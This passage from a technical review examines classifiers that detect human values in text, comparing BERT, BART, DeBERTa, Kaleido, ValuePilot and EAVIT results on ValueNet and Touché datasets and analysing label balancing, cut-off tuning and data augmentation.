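Classification software usually numbers its classes 0, 1 and 2. The numbering error suggested earlier could have happened if these stood for −1, 0 and +1, but the scoring program looked for classes called −1, 0 and 1. The program would then find nothing for −1, report the results for −1 under 0 and those for 0 under +1, and leave out the results for +1. The accuracy would still be correct, because it only counts matches between predicted and true classes.

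The figures below are moved back by one place. The row for +1 is a rough calculation from the accuracy and the label shares.

| BART, after the correction | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.54 |
| +1 (calculated) | about 0.7 | about 0.6 | about 0.6 |

These figures look like those of a normal model, with its best results on the most common label. BART's results on the balanced and augmented versions of the dataset have the same zeros, which suggests a fault in the code rather than a typing mistake. Confirming this inference would require the model's original predictions.

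If it is correct, BART did better than BERT on all three labels, and found about 60% of the +1 scenarios, compared with 39% for BERT. BART also reversed the sign more often. Its accuracy of 0.67 and squared error of 0.52 imply reversals in about 6% of scenarios. One would expect both differences from the change of loss function, but BART also has a different architecture from BERT, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the two changes.

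### Separate questions about relevance and valence

A single score loses information even before rounding. If +1 and −1 each have a probability of 45%, the best score is 0, the same as for a scenario unrelated to the value. Sorensen and colleagues avoid this by having Kaleido predict relevance and valence separately.

Kaleido is a fine-tuned version of Flan-T5, which takes text as input and returns text. Its scores are the probabilities it gives to the possible answers. For the example with probabilities of 55%, 15% and 30%, this design would give a relevance of 0.85. Among the relevant cases, about 65% would support the action and 35% would oppose it. Multiplying relevance by the difference between support and opposition gives 0.85 × (0.65 − 0.35) ≈ 0.25, the same number that squared error produces. Relevance and the difference can't be recovered from the 0.25 alone.

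The two answers can also change independently. Sorensen and colleagues compare "Leticia kisses Marco" with versions in which Marco doesn't agree or is sick. Consent is relevant in all three. It could support or oppose the kiss in the original version, but opposes it when Marco doesn't agree. Health normally has little to do with a kiss, but when Marco is sick it becomes relevant and opposes the kiss.

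Asking about relevance separately may help, though the evidence is indirect. The BERT that van der Meer and colleagues trained only on relevance had a macro-F1 of 0.66 on ValueNet, while Qiu and colleagues' results for BERT imply about 0.60 on the same question. The two teams may have used different settings, so the comparison is only weak evidence.

Kaleido receives the value as ordinary text, so it can use what Flan-T5 learned about words like "loyalty" in pre-training. It also learned two other tasks, listing relevant values and explaining them. Of its 874,000 training examples, 349,000 are about relevance, and each of the other three tasks has about 175,000.

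The irrelevant values in the relevance examples come from other situations, so many are probably easy to reject, such as economic well-being for the lie to a friend. These examples give the model little practice with values that almost apply. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that this training is closer to teaching the model to predict which values GPT-4 would list than which ones people would find relevant.

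### Scores on a continuous scale

Luo and colleagues give the network in ValuePilot a scenario and an action but no value, and it returns six scores at once, one for each value in their dataset. The encoder comes from T5, the model on which Flan-T5 is based. Further layers relate the scenario to the action and average the result over the text. A final tanh function, which ranges from −1 to +1, produces the scores. Computing six scores together is fast, but adding a seventh value would require new labels and more training, whereas a Kaleido user can type in a new value.

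The network's scores were within 0.2 of the dataset's scores in 66.7% of cases. They were within 0.05 in 40.0% of cases, compared with 25.6% for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The average error was 0.19 for the network and 0.24 for Gemini, a reduction of about 21%. The paper gives a reduction of 36.7%, but that figure fits a comparison with the weakest model, which had an average error of 0.30.

How good these results are depends on how the researchers handled missing values. Their formula averages over all six values for every test sample, but they built many scenarios around only one or two. Judging by the composition of the test set, about 43% of the scores are for values that the scenario was not built around. If the dataset records these as 0, a program that always returned 0 would be right at least 43% of the time at either margin. That would match or beat three of the four general models at the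 wide margin and beat ValuePilot's own network at the strict one. This problem would not arise if the researchers left missing values out of the average. Reporting a result for an always-zero program would have made the percentages easier to interpret.

The choice of encoder made little difference. T5 scored 66.7%, Flan-T5 66.0%, RoBERTa 65.7% and BERT 65.5%. Changing the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and the order of the training data had a larger effect. Scores ranged from 63.8% to 66.7% over seven configurations. The headline figure of 66.7% is the best of the seven, so it is slightly too high if that configuration was chosen using the test data.

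### A newer encoder on ValueNet

For *Prompt-Based Value Steering of Large Language Models*, Abbo and Belpaeme (2025) needed a model to detect values in chatbot responses. They chose a version of DeBERTa, a later relative of BERT, that another developer had fine-tuned on ValueNet. Like Qiu and colleagues' models, it takes a sentence and a value and returns +1, 0 or −1. They first checked it on ValueNet's test set. They rejected other models because the scores were low or because they didn't have enough information to reproduce them.

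| Value | BERT accuracy (Qiu and colleagues) | DeBERTa accuracy (Abbo and Belpaeme) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.71 |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Security | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Tradition | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Universalism | 0.51 | 0.58 |

The unweighted average over the ten values rises from 0.57 to 0.64. The largest gain is on power, where BERT scored close to random guessing among three labels. Each value has only about 214 test scenarios on average, so differences of a few points on a single value may be due to chance.

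DeBERTa gets 82% of the conformity scenarios right, but its macro-F1 there is only 0.57. Most conformity scenarios probably have the same label, and the model does much worse on the others. On hedonism, accuracy and macro-F1 are both 0.71, so the model does about equally well on all three labels.

Abbo and Belpaeme report an overall F1 of 0.66 for DeBERTa, weighted by how common each label and value is. BERT's equivalent score, calculated from its published results, is about 0.61. BART's would be about 0.66 if the correction above is right, in which case DeBERTa only matched what Qiu and colleagues achieved in 2022.

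The comparison also holds only if everyone used the same test data. ValueNet has original, balanced and augmented versions, and Abbo and Belpaeme refer to the ValueNet test set without naming a version.

### Models that read definitions

A large language model can be given the definition of a value in its prompt. *EAVIT* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) found that this works less well when the prompt defines all the values at once, and that the models tended to pick values from the beginning and end of the list. Asking about each value separately avoids this bias but uses more text, and the models then called a value relevant more than 60% of the time. Having them reason step by step first reduced that rate to 40%.

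EAVIT uses a small model to shorten the list. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2, an open model with 13 billion weights, to name the values in a text and explain each choice. GPT-4o-mini wrote the explanations for the training examples. The researchers also trained Llama 2 to reproduce each value's definition, which ValueNet's value tokens don't include.

At test time, EAVIT runs the small model five times on each text, because the model's answers vary. It accepts a value that appears in all five answers and rejects one that appears in none. For the remaining values, it sends the text and the relevant definitions to a larger model, which decides. On Touché23-ValueEval, a collection of arguments with 20 value labels, EAVIT sent an average of 3.3 values per text to the larger model.

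The shorter list lowered the cost and also improved the results on those arguments. With GPT-4o-mini as the larger model, EAVIT had an F1 of 0.66, compared with 0.57 when GPT-4o-mini worked alone and reasoned step by step about each value. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini also received the values that the small model had never named. The F1 fell from 0.67 to 0.59, and the amount of text per argument rose almost fivefold.

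On ValueNet, EAVIT reached a test accuracy of 0.78, the same as GPT-4o-mini prompted with one value at a time. EAVIT's small model therefore didn't improve accuracy, but EAVIT used only about a quarter of the text. Fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa scored between 0.55 and 0.61. GPT-4o-mini's score is strong for a small 2024 model with no special training on ValueNet. However, ValueNet had been public for years, and the model's pre-training data may have included its labels.

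It is also unclear whether the 0.78 measures accuracy on relevance alone or on the full task. Zhu and colleagues define their task as deciding whether a value is relevant, and in their prompts they ask for "relevant" or "irrelevant". If they scored ValueNet this way, their systems never had to distinguish promoting a value from violating it. BERT's score can't be used to tell which task they scored, because BERT rarely confuses promoting with violating. Its accuracy on the original data would be about 0.63 on relevance alone, hardly higher than its 0.61 on the full task.

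De la Cruz and colleagues have a model write the definitions too. It reads academic papers on a value theory and produces a description, keywords and examples for each value, which experts can correct. For achievement, the keywords include "ambition" and "prestige", and the examples include getting a promotion. A second model uses these to find the values in a text, and a third rates the text's support for or resistance to each one, with an extra category for texts that give a value a new meaning.

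This design can switch to another value theory without new training data. But the researchers compared only the second model's output with human labels, so the low scores mentioned earlier (a micro-F1 of about 0.33) measure how well values are detected, not how accurately support and resistance are rated.

### Using the circle of values

All these models can predict combinations of values that look odd under Schwartz's theory, such as two opposed values and none of their neighbours. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *Beyond Independent Labels*, tested whether Schwartz's circle of values could help. They trained DeBERTa to detect the 19 narrower values in single sentences, regardless of whether the sentence supports or opposes them.

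Normally, such a model gives each value a probability and reports every value whose probability passes the cut-off the researchers tuned for it. Their alternative scores whole sets of values. Each value in a set adds the log-odds of its probability, ln(p / (1 − p)), minus the log-odds of its cut-off. The set gains up to 0.1 for each pair of close neighbours on the circle, loses 0.2 for each pair of near-opposites, and loses 0.02 for every value after the first. The program reports the set with the highest total.

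These adjustments only affect close calls. Suppose the cut-off is 0.50 and the model has already identified one value confidently. An opposed value with a probability of 0.54 has a margin of 0.16. The penalty for adding it is 0.22, so the program leaves it out. At a probability of 0.60, the margin is 0.41, which exceeds the penalty, so the program includes it.

The resulting sets were more consistent with Schwartz's circle but no more accurate. F1 stayed the same, and the researchers had chosen the settings to keep it nearly constant on the validation data. Replacing the circle with a random order of values, or with data on which values tend to occur together, did not produce the same gain in consistency. This is partly to be expected, since only the program that uses Schwartz's circle directly penalises sets containing values that are opposites on it.

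Yeste and Rosso also used the circle in training by penalising the model more for errors farther from the correct value. This brought small gains, but a random order of values worked just as well. Describing the circle to Qwen2.5, a language model with 72 billion weights, changed its answers but did not make them as good as the trained system's.

The potential gain was small because only 901 of the 14,569 test sentences express more than one value. It could be larger for scenarios about actions, which often involve several values, but the rule would need to change. Someone who skips a friend's birthday to finish a project promotes achievement and goes against benevolence. The circle predicts this kind of conflict, so the rule for a model that also judges valence should favor opposite signs for opposed values. ValueNet can't be used to test this because it lacks labels for most of the values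 in each scenario.

### Which results can be compared

| System | Test data | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | ValueNet, original | +1, 0 or −1 for one value | Accuracy 0.61 |
| DeBERTa | ValueNet | +1, 0 or −1 for one value | Weighted F1 0.66 |
| EAVIT | ValueNet, augmented | Relevance, possibly also valence | Accuracy 0.78 |
| EAVIT | Touché23-ValueEval | Relevance of 20 values | F1 0.66 |
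| ValuePilot's network | ValuePilot's own scenarios | Six scores from −1 to +1 | 66.7% within 0.2 |
| Llama 4 Scout | Touché24-ValueEval, 7,600 texts | Presence of 19 values | Micro-F1 0.33 |

The five models in Qiu and colleagues' table share a test set, so their scores are the most directly comparable for ValueNet, apart from the problem with BART. DeBERTa's score is also comparable if Abbo and Belpaeme used the original version of the dataset. EAVIT's isn't, because the augmented version includes scenarios on which the workers disagreed, relabelled as "unrelated". The gap between 0.61 and 0.78 therefore doesn't measure progress since 2022. Zhu and colleagues' tests give a better estimate, with GPT-4o-mini at least 17 points ahead of BERT on the same data.

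DeBERTa and EAVIT both have an F1 of 0.66, but on different texts and tasks, so the two scores aren't comparable. ValuePilot's 66.7% measures closeness to GPT-4's scores on six values, so it can't be compared with either F1.

De la Cruz and colleagues and Yeste and Rosso both use Touché24-ValueEval, but they probably test on different sentences. The 7,600 texts in De la Cruz and colleagues' study are probably the validation sentences that express at least one value, because Yeste and Rosso count the same number of those. Yeste and Rosso report their results on a separate test set, in which about half the sentences express no value. A model that finds values everywhere would have lower precision on that test set than on the 7,600 texts.

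## Label balancing

ValueNet is unbalanced across both labels and values. By the earlier estimate, about 48% of the test scenarios are labeled −1 and only 18% are labeled +1. Benevolence also has far more scenarios than other values. A dataset can have one imbalance without the other. For example, a dataset with 3,000 benevolence scenarios and 300 power scenarios could still have equal numbers of +1, 0 and −1 labels for each value.

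An imbalance between labels makes a model lean towards the labels that were common in training when a text is ambiguous, so it misses many +1 scenarios. An imbalance between values leaves less training data for the rarer values, and the most common values dominate the overall score. BERT's accuracy on the original ValueNet is 0.61 overall, but the unweighted average over the ten values is 0.57.

During collection, Qiu and colleagues selected workers using scenarios from the values that had more of them, partly to keep the final dataset balanced, but benevolence still ended up with the most scenarios. Van der Meer and colleagues later balanced their evaluation set so that all ten values occur equally often. This gives each value equal weight in the score, but it doesn't add training examples of rare values.

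### Four ways to balance

**Removal** discards examples with common labels. If ValueNet's training data has the same label mix as its test data, making the three labels equally common would leave 18% of the data for each label, or 54% in total (about 8,700 of 16,030 scenarios).

**Repetition**, also called upsampling, copies examples with rare labels. Each +1 scenario would have to appear about 2.7 times to match the number of −1 scenarios. This keeps all the data but adds no new text, so the model may memorise the repeated sentences. As with paraphrased scenarios, researchers need to keep all copies of a scenario in the same split.

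**Loss weighting** makes errors on rare labels count for more during training. If ℓᵢ is the loss on example i and w(yᵢ) is the weight of its label, training minimises

L = (1/n) Σ w(yᵢ) ℓᵢ.

Dividing one third by each label's share gives weights of about 0.69 for −1, 0.98 for 0 and 1.85 for +1. On average, these weights have the same effect as repetition, without a longer training run. Both methods magnify labelling mistakes, because a scenario that workers wrongly labelled +1 counts almost twice.

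**Threshold adjustment** changes the cut-off at which a score becomes a label, without changing the training. It takes little compute and is easy to reverse, but it needs enough validation examples to choose a good cut-off. It also doesn't change what the model has learned, so no cut-off will help if the model scores power scenarios no better than chance.

With any of these methods, a model that predicts a rare label more often will usually find more true cases but also produce more false positives.

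### Correcting for changed label shares

A model's probabilities partly reflect how common each label was in training. If the shares change, one can correct the probabilities without retraining:

new probability ∝ old probability × (new share / old share).

The results must then be rescaled to add up to 1. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) derives this correction from Bayes' theorem. Under the theorem, the probability of a label given a text is proportional to the label's share times the probability of that text among examples with the label. Dividing by the old share and multiplying by the new one therefore replaces the old share with the current one.

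Suppose a model's training data has 50% −1 labels, 28% 0 labels and 22% +1 labels. The first row below shows the probabilities the model returns for one scenario. The last two rows show the formula's results for two different sets of new label shares.

| Invented example | −1 | 0 | +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's output | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Share in training | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Output divided by share | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.59 |
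| Corrected for equal shares | 0.24 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| Corrected for shares of 0.12, 0.80 and 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.14 |

When the labels have equal shares, the most likely label changes from −1 to +1. Without the text, the model would have given +1 a probability of 22% and −1 a probability of 50%. The text raised +1 to 35% and lowered −1 to 40%, but −1 stayed ahead because it was so common in training. In this example, +1 overtakes −1 once it is just over half as common as −1. In the training data, it was 44% as common.

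Equal shares are not always the right target. The last row shows a setting where 80% of scenarios are unrelated, as might happen with everyday text. In that setting, the same output makes "unrelated" the most likely label by a wide margin.

The correction works only if the shares of the labels change while the texts within each label stay the same, which *Shift Happens* (2021) calls prior probability shift. That condition would probably fail if a ValueNet model were applied to everyday text, because even the unrelated scenarios in ValueNet contain value keywords, while most unrelated everyday sentences do not. The correction would account for the larger share of unrelated texts but not for their different wording.

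The correction also has less effect on models that round a single score. In the example, the score that minimizes squared error is 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05 before the correction and about 0.24 after it. Both round to 0, so a regression model like BERT would output "unrelated" either way, while a classifier like BART would switch from −1 to +1.

### The balanced version of ValueNet

Qiu and colleagues made their balanced version by removing some of the −1 and 0 scenarios for benevolence, the value with the most scenarios. This makes benevolence smaller and raises its share of +1 labels. The other nine values keep their original scenarios and label mixes, so the dataset is only partly balanced.

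| Model | Version | Accuracy | Recall on −1 | Recall on 0 | Recall on +1 | Precision on +1 | F1 on +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | Original | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| fastText | Balanced | 0.59 | 0.76 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| BERT | Original | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| BERT | Balanced | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| DistilBERT | Original | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
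| DistilBERT | Balanced | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.50 |

BERT identified more of the +1 scenarios, but its precision on the +1 label fell, so F1 stayed at 0.51. It identified far fewer of the −1 scenarios. If both versions use the same test set, BERT got about 15 more +1 scenarios and about 20 more 0 scenarios right, but about 120 fewer −1 scenarios.

With balancing, BERT's accuracy fell. Its average recall across the three labels, which counts each label equally, also fell, from 0.56 to 0.54, and its macro-F1 fell from 0.58 to 0.55. DistilBERT declined slightly on both average recall and macro-F1, and fastText barely changed. Lower accuracy alone would not count against balancing, because balancing is meant to give rare labels more weight.

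Rounding may explain part of this. With fewer −1 scenarios in training, a regression model's scores rise. A score that rises from −0.55 to −0.45 rounds to 0 instead of −1, but only scores already near 0.5 can become +1. By a rough calculation from the published figures, BERT returned −1 for 49% of test scenarios after training on the original version and 41% after training on the balanced one. Most of that drop went to 0 answers, which rose from 41% to 47%, while +1 answers rose from 10% to 13%.

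BART doesn't round, so it would be a useful comparison, but its published figures have the problem described earlier. If the proposed correction is right, BART's recall on +1 rose from about 0.6 to 0.7 while its precision fell from about 0.7 to 0.6, so F1 again barely changed. RoBERTa doesn't provide a useful comparison either, because all eleven of its published figures are identical for the two versions. Two separate training runs on different data would almost never match this closely. The most likely explanation is that someone copied the wrong row, although the researchers could also have tested the original RoBERTa model twice by mistake.

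### Whether the test set changed

The comparison above depends on whether Qiu and colleagues also removed scenarios from the test set, which they don't state in the paper's text. Removing test scenarios can lower accuracy without any change in the model. BERT's original recalls would give an accuracy of (0.74 + 0.55 + 0.39) / 3 = 0.56 on a test set with equal label shares, about the same as its score on the balanced version.

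Applying the earlier estimation method to the balanced results for fastText, BERT and DistilBERT gives an average label mix of about 50% for −1, 31% for 0 and 19% for +1. Each share is within about three percentage points of the estimate for the original version, so the mix hardly changed.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the researchers kept the original test set. Removing a tenth of the test scenarios, all labelled −1 or 0, would have raised the share of +1 only from 18% to 20%. The published figures have two decimal places, too few to detect such a small difference.

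### Results for each value

Qiu and colleagues also report BERT's accuracy on each value.

| Value | Original | Balanced | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.03 |
| Stimulation | 0.58 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| Hedonism | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
| Achievement | 0.56 | 0.53 | −0.03 |
| Power | 0.35 | 0.41 | +0.06 |
| Security | 0.52 | 0.50 | −0.02 |
| Conformity | 0.82 | 0.83 | +0.01 |
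| Tradition | 0.60 | 0.61 | +0.01 |
| Benevolence | 0.68 | 0.58 | −0.10 |
| Universalism | 0.51 | 0.50 | −0.01 |

Benevolence changed the most, and because it is so common, it accounts for much of the fall in overall accuracy. The unweighted average over the ten values fell by less than two points. Reducing benevolence didn't clearly help the other values. Power gained six points, but five of the other eight declined, and changes of this size may be due to chance.

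The researchers attribute the loss on benevolence to its smaller number of scenarios, but the changed label mix could be just as important. If the test set still has the original mix, a model trained with fewer −1 scenarios will return −1 too rarely for benevolence. Removing the same number of benevolence scenarios at random, without changing the mix, would separate the two explanations. Another test would be to apply the share correction to the balanced model's probabilities. If that restored most of the lost accuracy, the missing data would not be the main problem.

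### Rare values in arguments

More evidence comes from a related task, detecting which values a text expresses. Its labels are "present" and "absent", and "absent" is usually far more common. The results show what happens to rare labels, but not how balancing affects a model's ability to tell promoting a value from violating it.

In *I2C Huelva at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, El Balima Cordero, Mata Vázquez and colleagues (2023) removed some of the arguments that didn't express a given value from the training data. Of the 4,314 original arguments, 198 expressed stimulation and 1,116 expressed self-direction of action. For stimulation, they compared the original data with an equal split and with a milder reduction that kept 990 of the arguments that didn't express it.

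| Value and training data | F1 on "present" | F1 on "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| Stimulation, original | 0.16 | 0.98 |
| Stimulation, equal numbers | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| Stimulation, milder removal | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| Self-direction of action, original | 0.51 | 0.85 |
| Self-direction of action, equal numbers | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Self-direction of action, milder removal | 0.60 | 0.86 |

For stimulation, an equal split of positive and negative arguments left fewer than 400 for training, and the model produced many false positives. Keeping five negative arguments for every positive one worked much better. For self-direction of action, an equal split still left more than 2,200 arguments and improved F1 on "present". How much balancing helps therefore seems to depend on how much data is left.

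The improvement on stimulation, from 0.16 to 0.30, is less certain than it looks. The researchers tested on 10% of their data, which would contain only about 25 arguments expressing stimulation. They also left out the validation data, so they may have used test results to choose how much to remove. In the competition's official test, their best system scored 0.25 on stimulation and 0.46 on overall F1, compared with 0.05 and 0.42 for the organisers' BERT. The higher stimulation score supports a real gain on a rare value, though the systems may have differed in more than balancing.

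### Repeating rare values in news texts

The 2024 Touché competition used sentences from news articles and political manifestos, labelled with the 19 narrower Schwartz values. In *Edward Said at Touché*, Aydin, Shaar and Cardie (2024) repeated examples of weakly detected values four times. They fine-tuned large versions of RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each with and without the repetition.

| Model | Detecting values, macro-F1 | Telling attained from constrained, macro-F1 |
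|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original data | 0.23 | 0.84 |
| RoBERTa, with repetition | 0.28 | 0.83 |
| DeBERTa, original data | 0.26 | 0.85 |
| DeBERTa, with repetition | 0.26 | 0.84 |

The right-hand column comes from a separate subtask, close to valence, in which the system decides whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained. Repetition improved detection for RoBERTa only, and both models got slightly worse at the second subtask. The paper attributes gains of four and two points on the two subtasks to upsampling, but those figures match the differences between the submitted system and the organisers' BERT, so they don't measure the effect of upsampling.

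As one would expect, RoBERTa gained most on the ten values with repeated examples. Its F1 rose by an average of 7.5 points on those values and about 3 points on the other nine. DeBERTa's F1 rose by an average of only 0.3 points on the same ten values.

One reason may be that the researchers chose which values to upsample based on RoBERTa's weak results. Some of those results may have been low because of an unlucky training run, and would have improved in the next run without upsampling. The researchers used a single random seed, so their results don't show whether an improvement came from upsampling or from a luckier run.

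On the leaderboard in Touché's *Human Value Detection 2024* (2024), one team's RoBERTa run scored 0.37, apparently with loss weighting, judging by its name. The team's unweighted run also scored 0.37, but it trained on about a third more data because it included the validation sentences. Weighting may have made up for the smaller training set, but testing this would require weighted and unweighted runs on the same data.

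### Moving the cut-off

Touché counted a value as present if a system's confidence was at least 0.5. That is a natural cut-off for accuracy but usually too high for F1. For one value, F1 can be written as

F1 = 2 × correct detections / (texts returned + texts that have the value).

F1 is twice the number of correctly returned texts, divided by the number of texts returned plus the number that have the value. Returning one more text, with probability p of having the value, adds 2p to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 whenever p is greater than F1/2. If a model's F1 is 0.30, it should return any text with a probability above 0.15. A cut-off of 0.5 would be best only for a perfect model, whose F1 is 1.

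*Human Values in a Single Sentence* trained DeBERTa on the competition data without any balancing and used the validation sentences to choose one cut-off for all 19 values. Averaged over three training runs, macro-F1 on the test set rose from 0.282 at a cut-off of 0.5 to 0.315 at the tuned cut-off of about 0.30. RoBERTa improved from 0.267 to 0.309. Both models improved in every run, so these results are stronger evidence than the single runs with repeated examples. Adding word lists, topics or previous sentences raised DeBERTa's score by at most another 0.005, too little to distinguish from variation between runs.

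The tuned DeBERTa's apparent win over the competition is doubtful. The paper describes 0.28 as the best official English result, but Touché's leaderboard has several runs at 0.37 based on RoBERTa or DeBERTa, which were pre-trained mainly on English, and the top run reached 0.39. The gain from moving the cut-off doesn't depend on this comparison, because the trained models are the same before and after the move.

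Rare values were still harder to detect after tuning. The eight values found in fewer than 2% of sentences had an average F1 of 0.24, compared with 0.40 for the six found in more than 4%. Humility, with only 31 test sentences, scored 0.02.

Rarity explains only part of the difference in F1 between values. Concern for nature appears in 2.0% of sentences and had the highest F1, 0.58. Tradition appears in only 1.4% but had the second-highest, 0.47. Self-direction of action is more common, at 3.5%, but scored 0.22. The researchers note that texts about nature and tradition use distinctive words such as "climate" and "religion", while self-direction can be expressed in almost any words. Giving existing examples more weight may therefore do little to help a model recognize a value like self-direction. The model probably needs more varied examples, or more context than one sentence provides.

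### When balancing helps

Balancing makes sense when rare labels matter more than overall accuracy, so the developer first needs to check which label is rare. Someone screening an agent's planned actions for violations cares most about −1, which is the most common label in ValueNet. The balanced version would be a poor choice for this because balancing lowered BERT's recall on −1 from 0.74 to 0.62. Someone searching for actions that promote a value has more reason to favour +1, if extra false alarms are acceptable.

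The other good reason to balance labels is that their shares may differ between training and use. In the competition data, for example, only 28% of the sentences originally written in English express any value, compared with 54% of those translated from other languages. With the same model and cut-off, macro-F1 was 0.254 on the English sentences and 0.320 on the translated ones. The gap disappeared when the researchers resampled the translated sentences to have as many values per sentence as the English ones. The English score was lower because F1 is harder to keep high when there are fewer true cases, not because the model was worse at reading English.

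If a value falls from 3% of texts to 1.5%, the share correction lowers an output of 0.30 to about 0.17. Without the correction, a cut-off of 0.30 would produce many more false alarms than the developer intended.

To use the correction, a developer has to know the new shares. By labelling 200 randomly chosen scenarios, they could estimate a share of 18% to within about five percentage points. While labelling, they would also see whether the texts differ from the training data, in which case correcting for the new shares won't be enough.

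If the shares are the same and every mistake is equally serious, there is little reason to balance the labels. In the worked example, with the original shares, −1 is correct 40% of the time and +1 is correct 35% of the time, so switching to +1 would lower accuracy. When balancing is useful, moving the cut-off is a sensible first step because it needs no retraining and discards no data.

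## Data augmentation

Data augmentation adds training examples, whereas balancing changes how much the existing ones count. Researchers make the new examples by relabelling, recombining, rewriting or generating text. People rarely label these examples one by one, so each method relies on an assumption about the correct label. If that assumption is often wrong, the model learns more mistakes from the added data.

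### Contested scenarios relabelled as "unrelated"

Qiu and colleagues augmented ValueNet with existing scenarios that had failed the agreement filter because fewer than three of the four workers gave the same answer. They labeled these scenarios 0, "unrelated".

The workers' votes don't support that label. A scenario with three "unrelated" votes would have passed the filter, so a rejected scenario has at most two. At least half of the workers therefore thought the value was relevant. The table lists every combination of four votes that fails the filter.

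| Votes | Average vote | Workers who found the value relevant | Label in the augmented version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 2 no | 0 | 4 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 yes, 1 no, 1 unrelated | +0.25 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 no, 1 yes, 1 unrelated | −0.25 | 3 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 yes, 2 unrelated | +0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 no, 2 unrelated | −0.50 | 2 of 4 | 0 |
| 2 unrelated, 1 yes, 1 no | 0 | 2 of 4 | 0 |

The lie to protect a friend's feelings could easily fall in the first row. All four workers might agree that benevolence matters and disagree only about whether the lie upholds or violates it. The augmented version would give this scenario the same label as one unrelated to benevolence.

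For regression models trained with squared error, the label is defensible in the first and last rows, because the best score for a scenario is its average vote, which is 0 in those rows. This defence fails for the other four rows. It also doesn't apply if 0 is taken to mean that the value plays "no apparent role", as Van der Meer and colleagues took it when they trained their relevance models. On the augmented data, this reading would treat many of the most value-laden scenarios as examples where the value is irrelevant.

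The next table compares the published results for the original and augmented versions. The macro-F1 scores are calculated from the three F1 scores.

| Model | Accuracy | F1 on −1 | F1 on 0 | F1 on +1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fastText | 0.58 → 0.52 | 0.70 → 0.58 | 0.46 → 0.52 | 0.43 → 0.29 | 0.53 → 0.46 |
| BERT | 0.61 → 0.58 | 0.73 → 0.67 | 0.50 → 0.55 | 0.51 → 0.41 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
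| DistilBERT | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.52 → 0.57 | 0.47 → 0.41 | 0.57 → 0.55 |
| RoBERTa | 0.55 → 0.61 | 0.65 → 0.70 | 0.51 → 0.56 | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.50 → 0.56 |

Three of the four models got better at identifying label 0 and worse at identifying the other two. BERT predicted +1 less often, and its precision on that label rose from 0.71 to 0.78 while its recall fell from 0.39 to 0.28. In a test set of 2,138 scenarios with the label mix estimated earlier, BERT would correctly label about 150 more of the 0 scenarios, but about 165 fewer of the −1 scenarios and 40 fewer of the +1 scenarios.

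Rounding can't be the whole reason, because fastText chooses a label directly and its recall on +1 still fell from 0.35 to 0.18. BART's macro-F1 rose from 0.43 to 0.44, but these figures mean little while its F1 on −1 is zero. If the correction proposed earlier is right, BART's recall on +1 also fell, from about 0.6 to about 0.35.

RoBERTa seems to be the exception, but as noted earlier, its figures for the original version may belong to the balanced one. If so, RoBERTa improved relative to the balanced version, as did BERT (from 0.57 to 0.58) and DistilBERT (from 0.57 to 0.60).

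Qiu and colleagues report that BERT's accuracy fell on seven of the ten values, with the largest drops on stimulation and universalism (nine points each) and achievement (eight). Accuracy rose four points on tradition and three on self-direction, and stayed at 0.82 on conformity. The unweighted average over the ten values fell from 0.57 to 0.54.

### Whether the augmented test set is different

These comparisons all assume that the test set stayed the same. If the researchers also added contested scenarios to the test set, a fall in accuracy could just mean that the test became harder. The paper's text doesn't settle this, but the published scores provide some evidence. Applying the earlier estimation method to the augmented results for fastText, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa gives an estimated average test mix of about 51% for −1, 32% for 0 and 17% for +1, compared with 48%, 34% and 18% for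 the original version.

Adding even 214 contested scenarios, a tenth of the test set, would have raised the share of 0 from 34% to 40%, but the estimated share fell slightly. BERT went from answering 0 about 41% of the time to about 57%, so the training data must have gained many of these scenarios. Qiu and colleagues therefore probably augmented only the training data, which would make the accuracies comparable. Counting the labels in the released test file would confirm this.

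An unchanged test set also has a drawback, because it contains no contested scenarios and so can't show whether the augmented model handles them better. A score near 0 might be a sensible default in practice for an action that divides people, but a model gets no credit for it on this test.

The inference also affects how to read EAVIT's accuracy of 0.78. Zhu and colleagues describe their ValueNet data as the augmented version, but the test accuracies they report, 0.61 for BERT and 0.55 for RoBERTa, are Qiu and colleagues' figures for the original version. The figures for the augmented version are 0.58 and 0.61. Zhu and colleagues may have used the original data or copied figures from the wrong rows. If both versions share a test set, the choice of version is no reason to avoid comparing 0.78 with BERT's 0.61, but it is still unclear whether EAVIT had to judge valence as well as relevance.

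### Irrelevant values taken from other situations

Sorensen and colleagues made ValuePrism's examples of irrelevance by pairing situations with items that GPT-4 had listed for other situations. These examples, known as contrastive negatives, make up about half of the dataset's 437,000 relevance examples.

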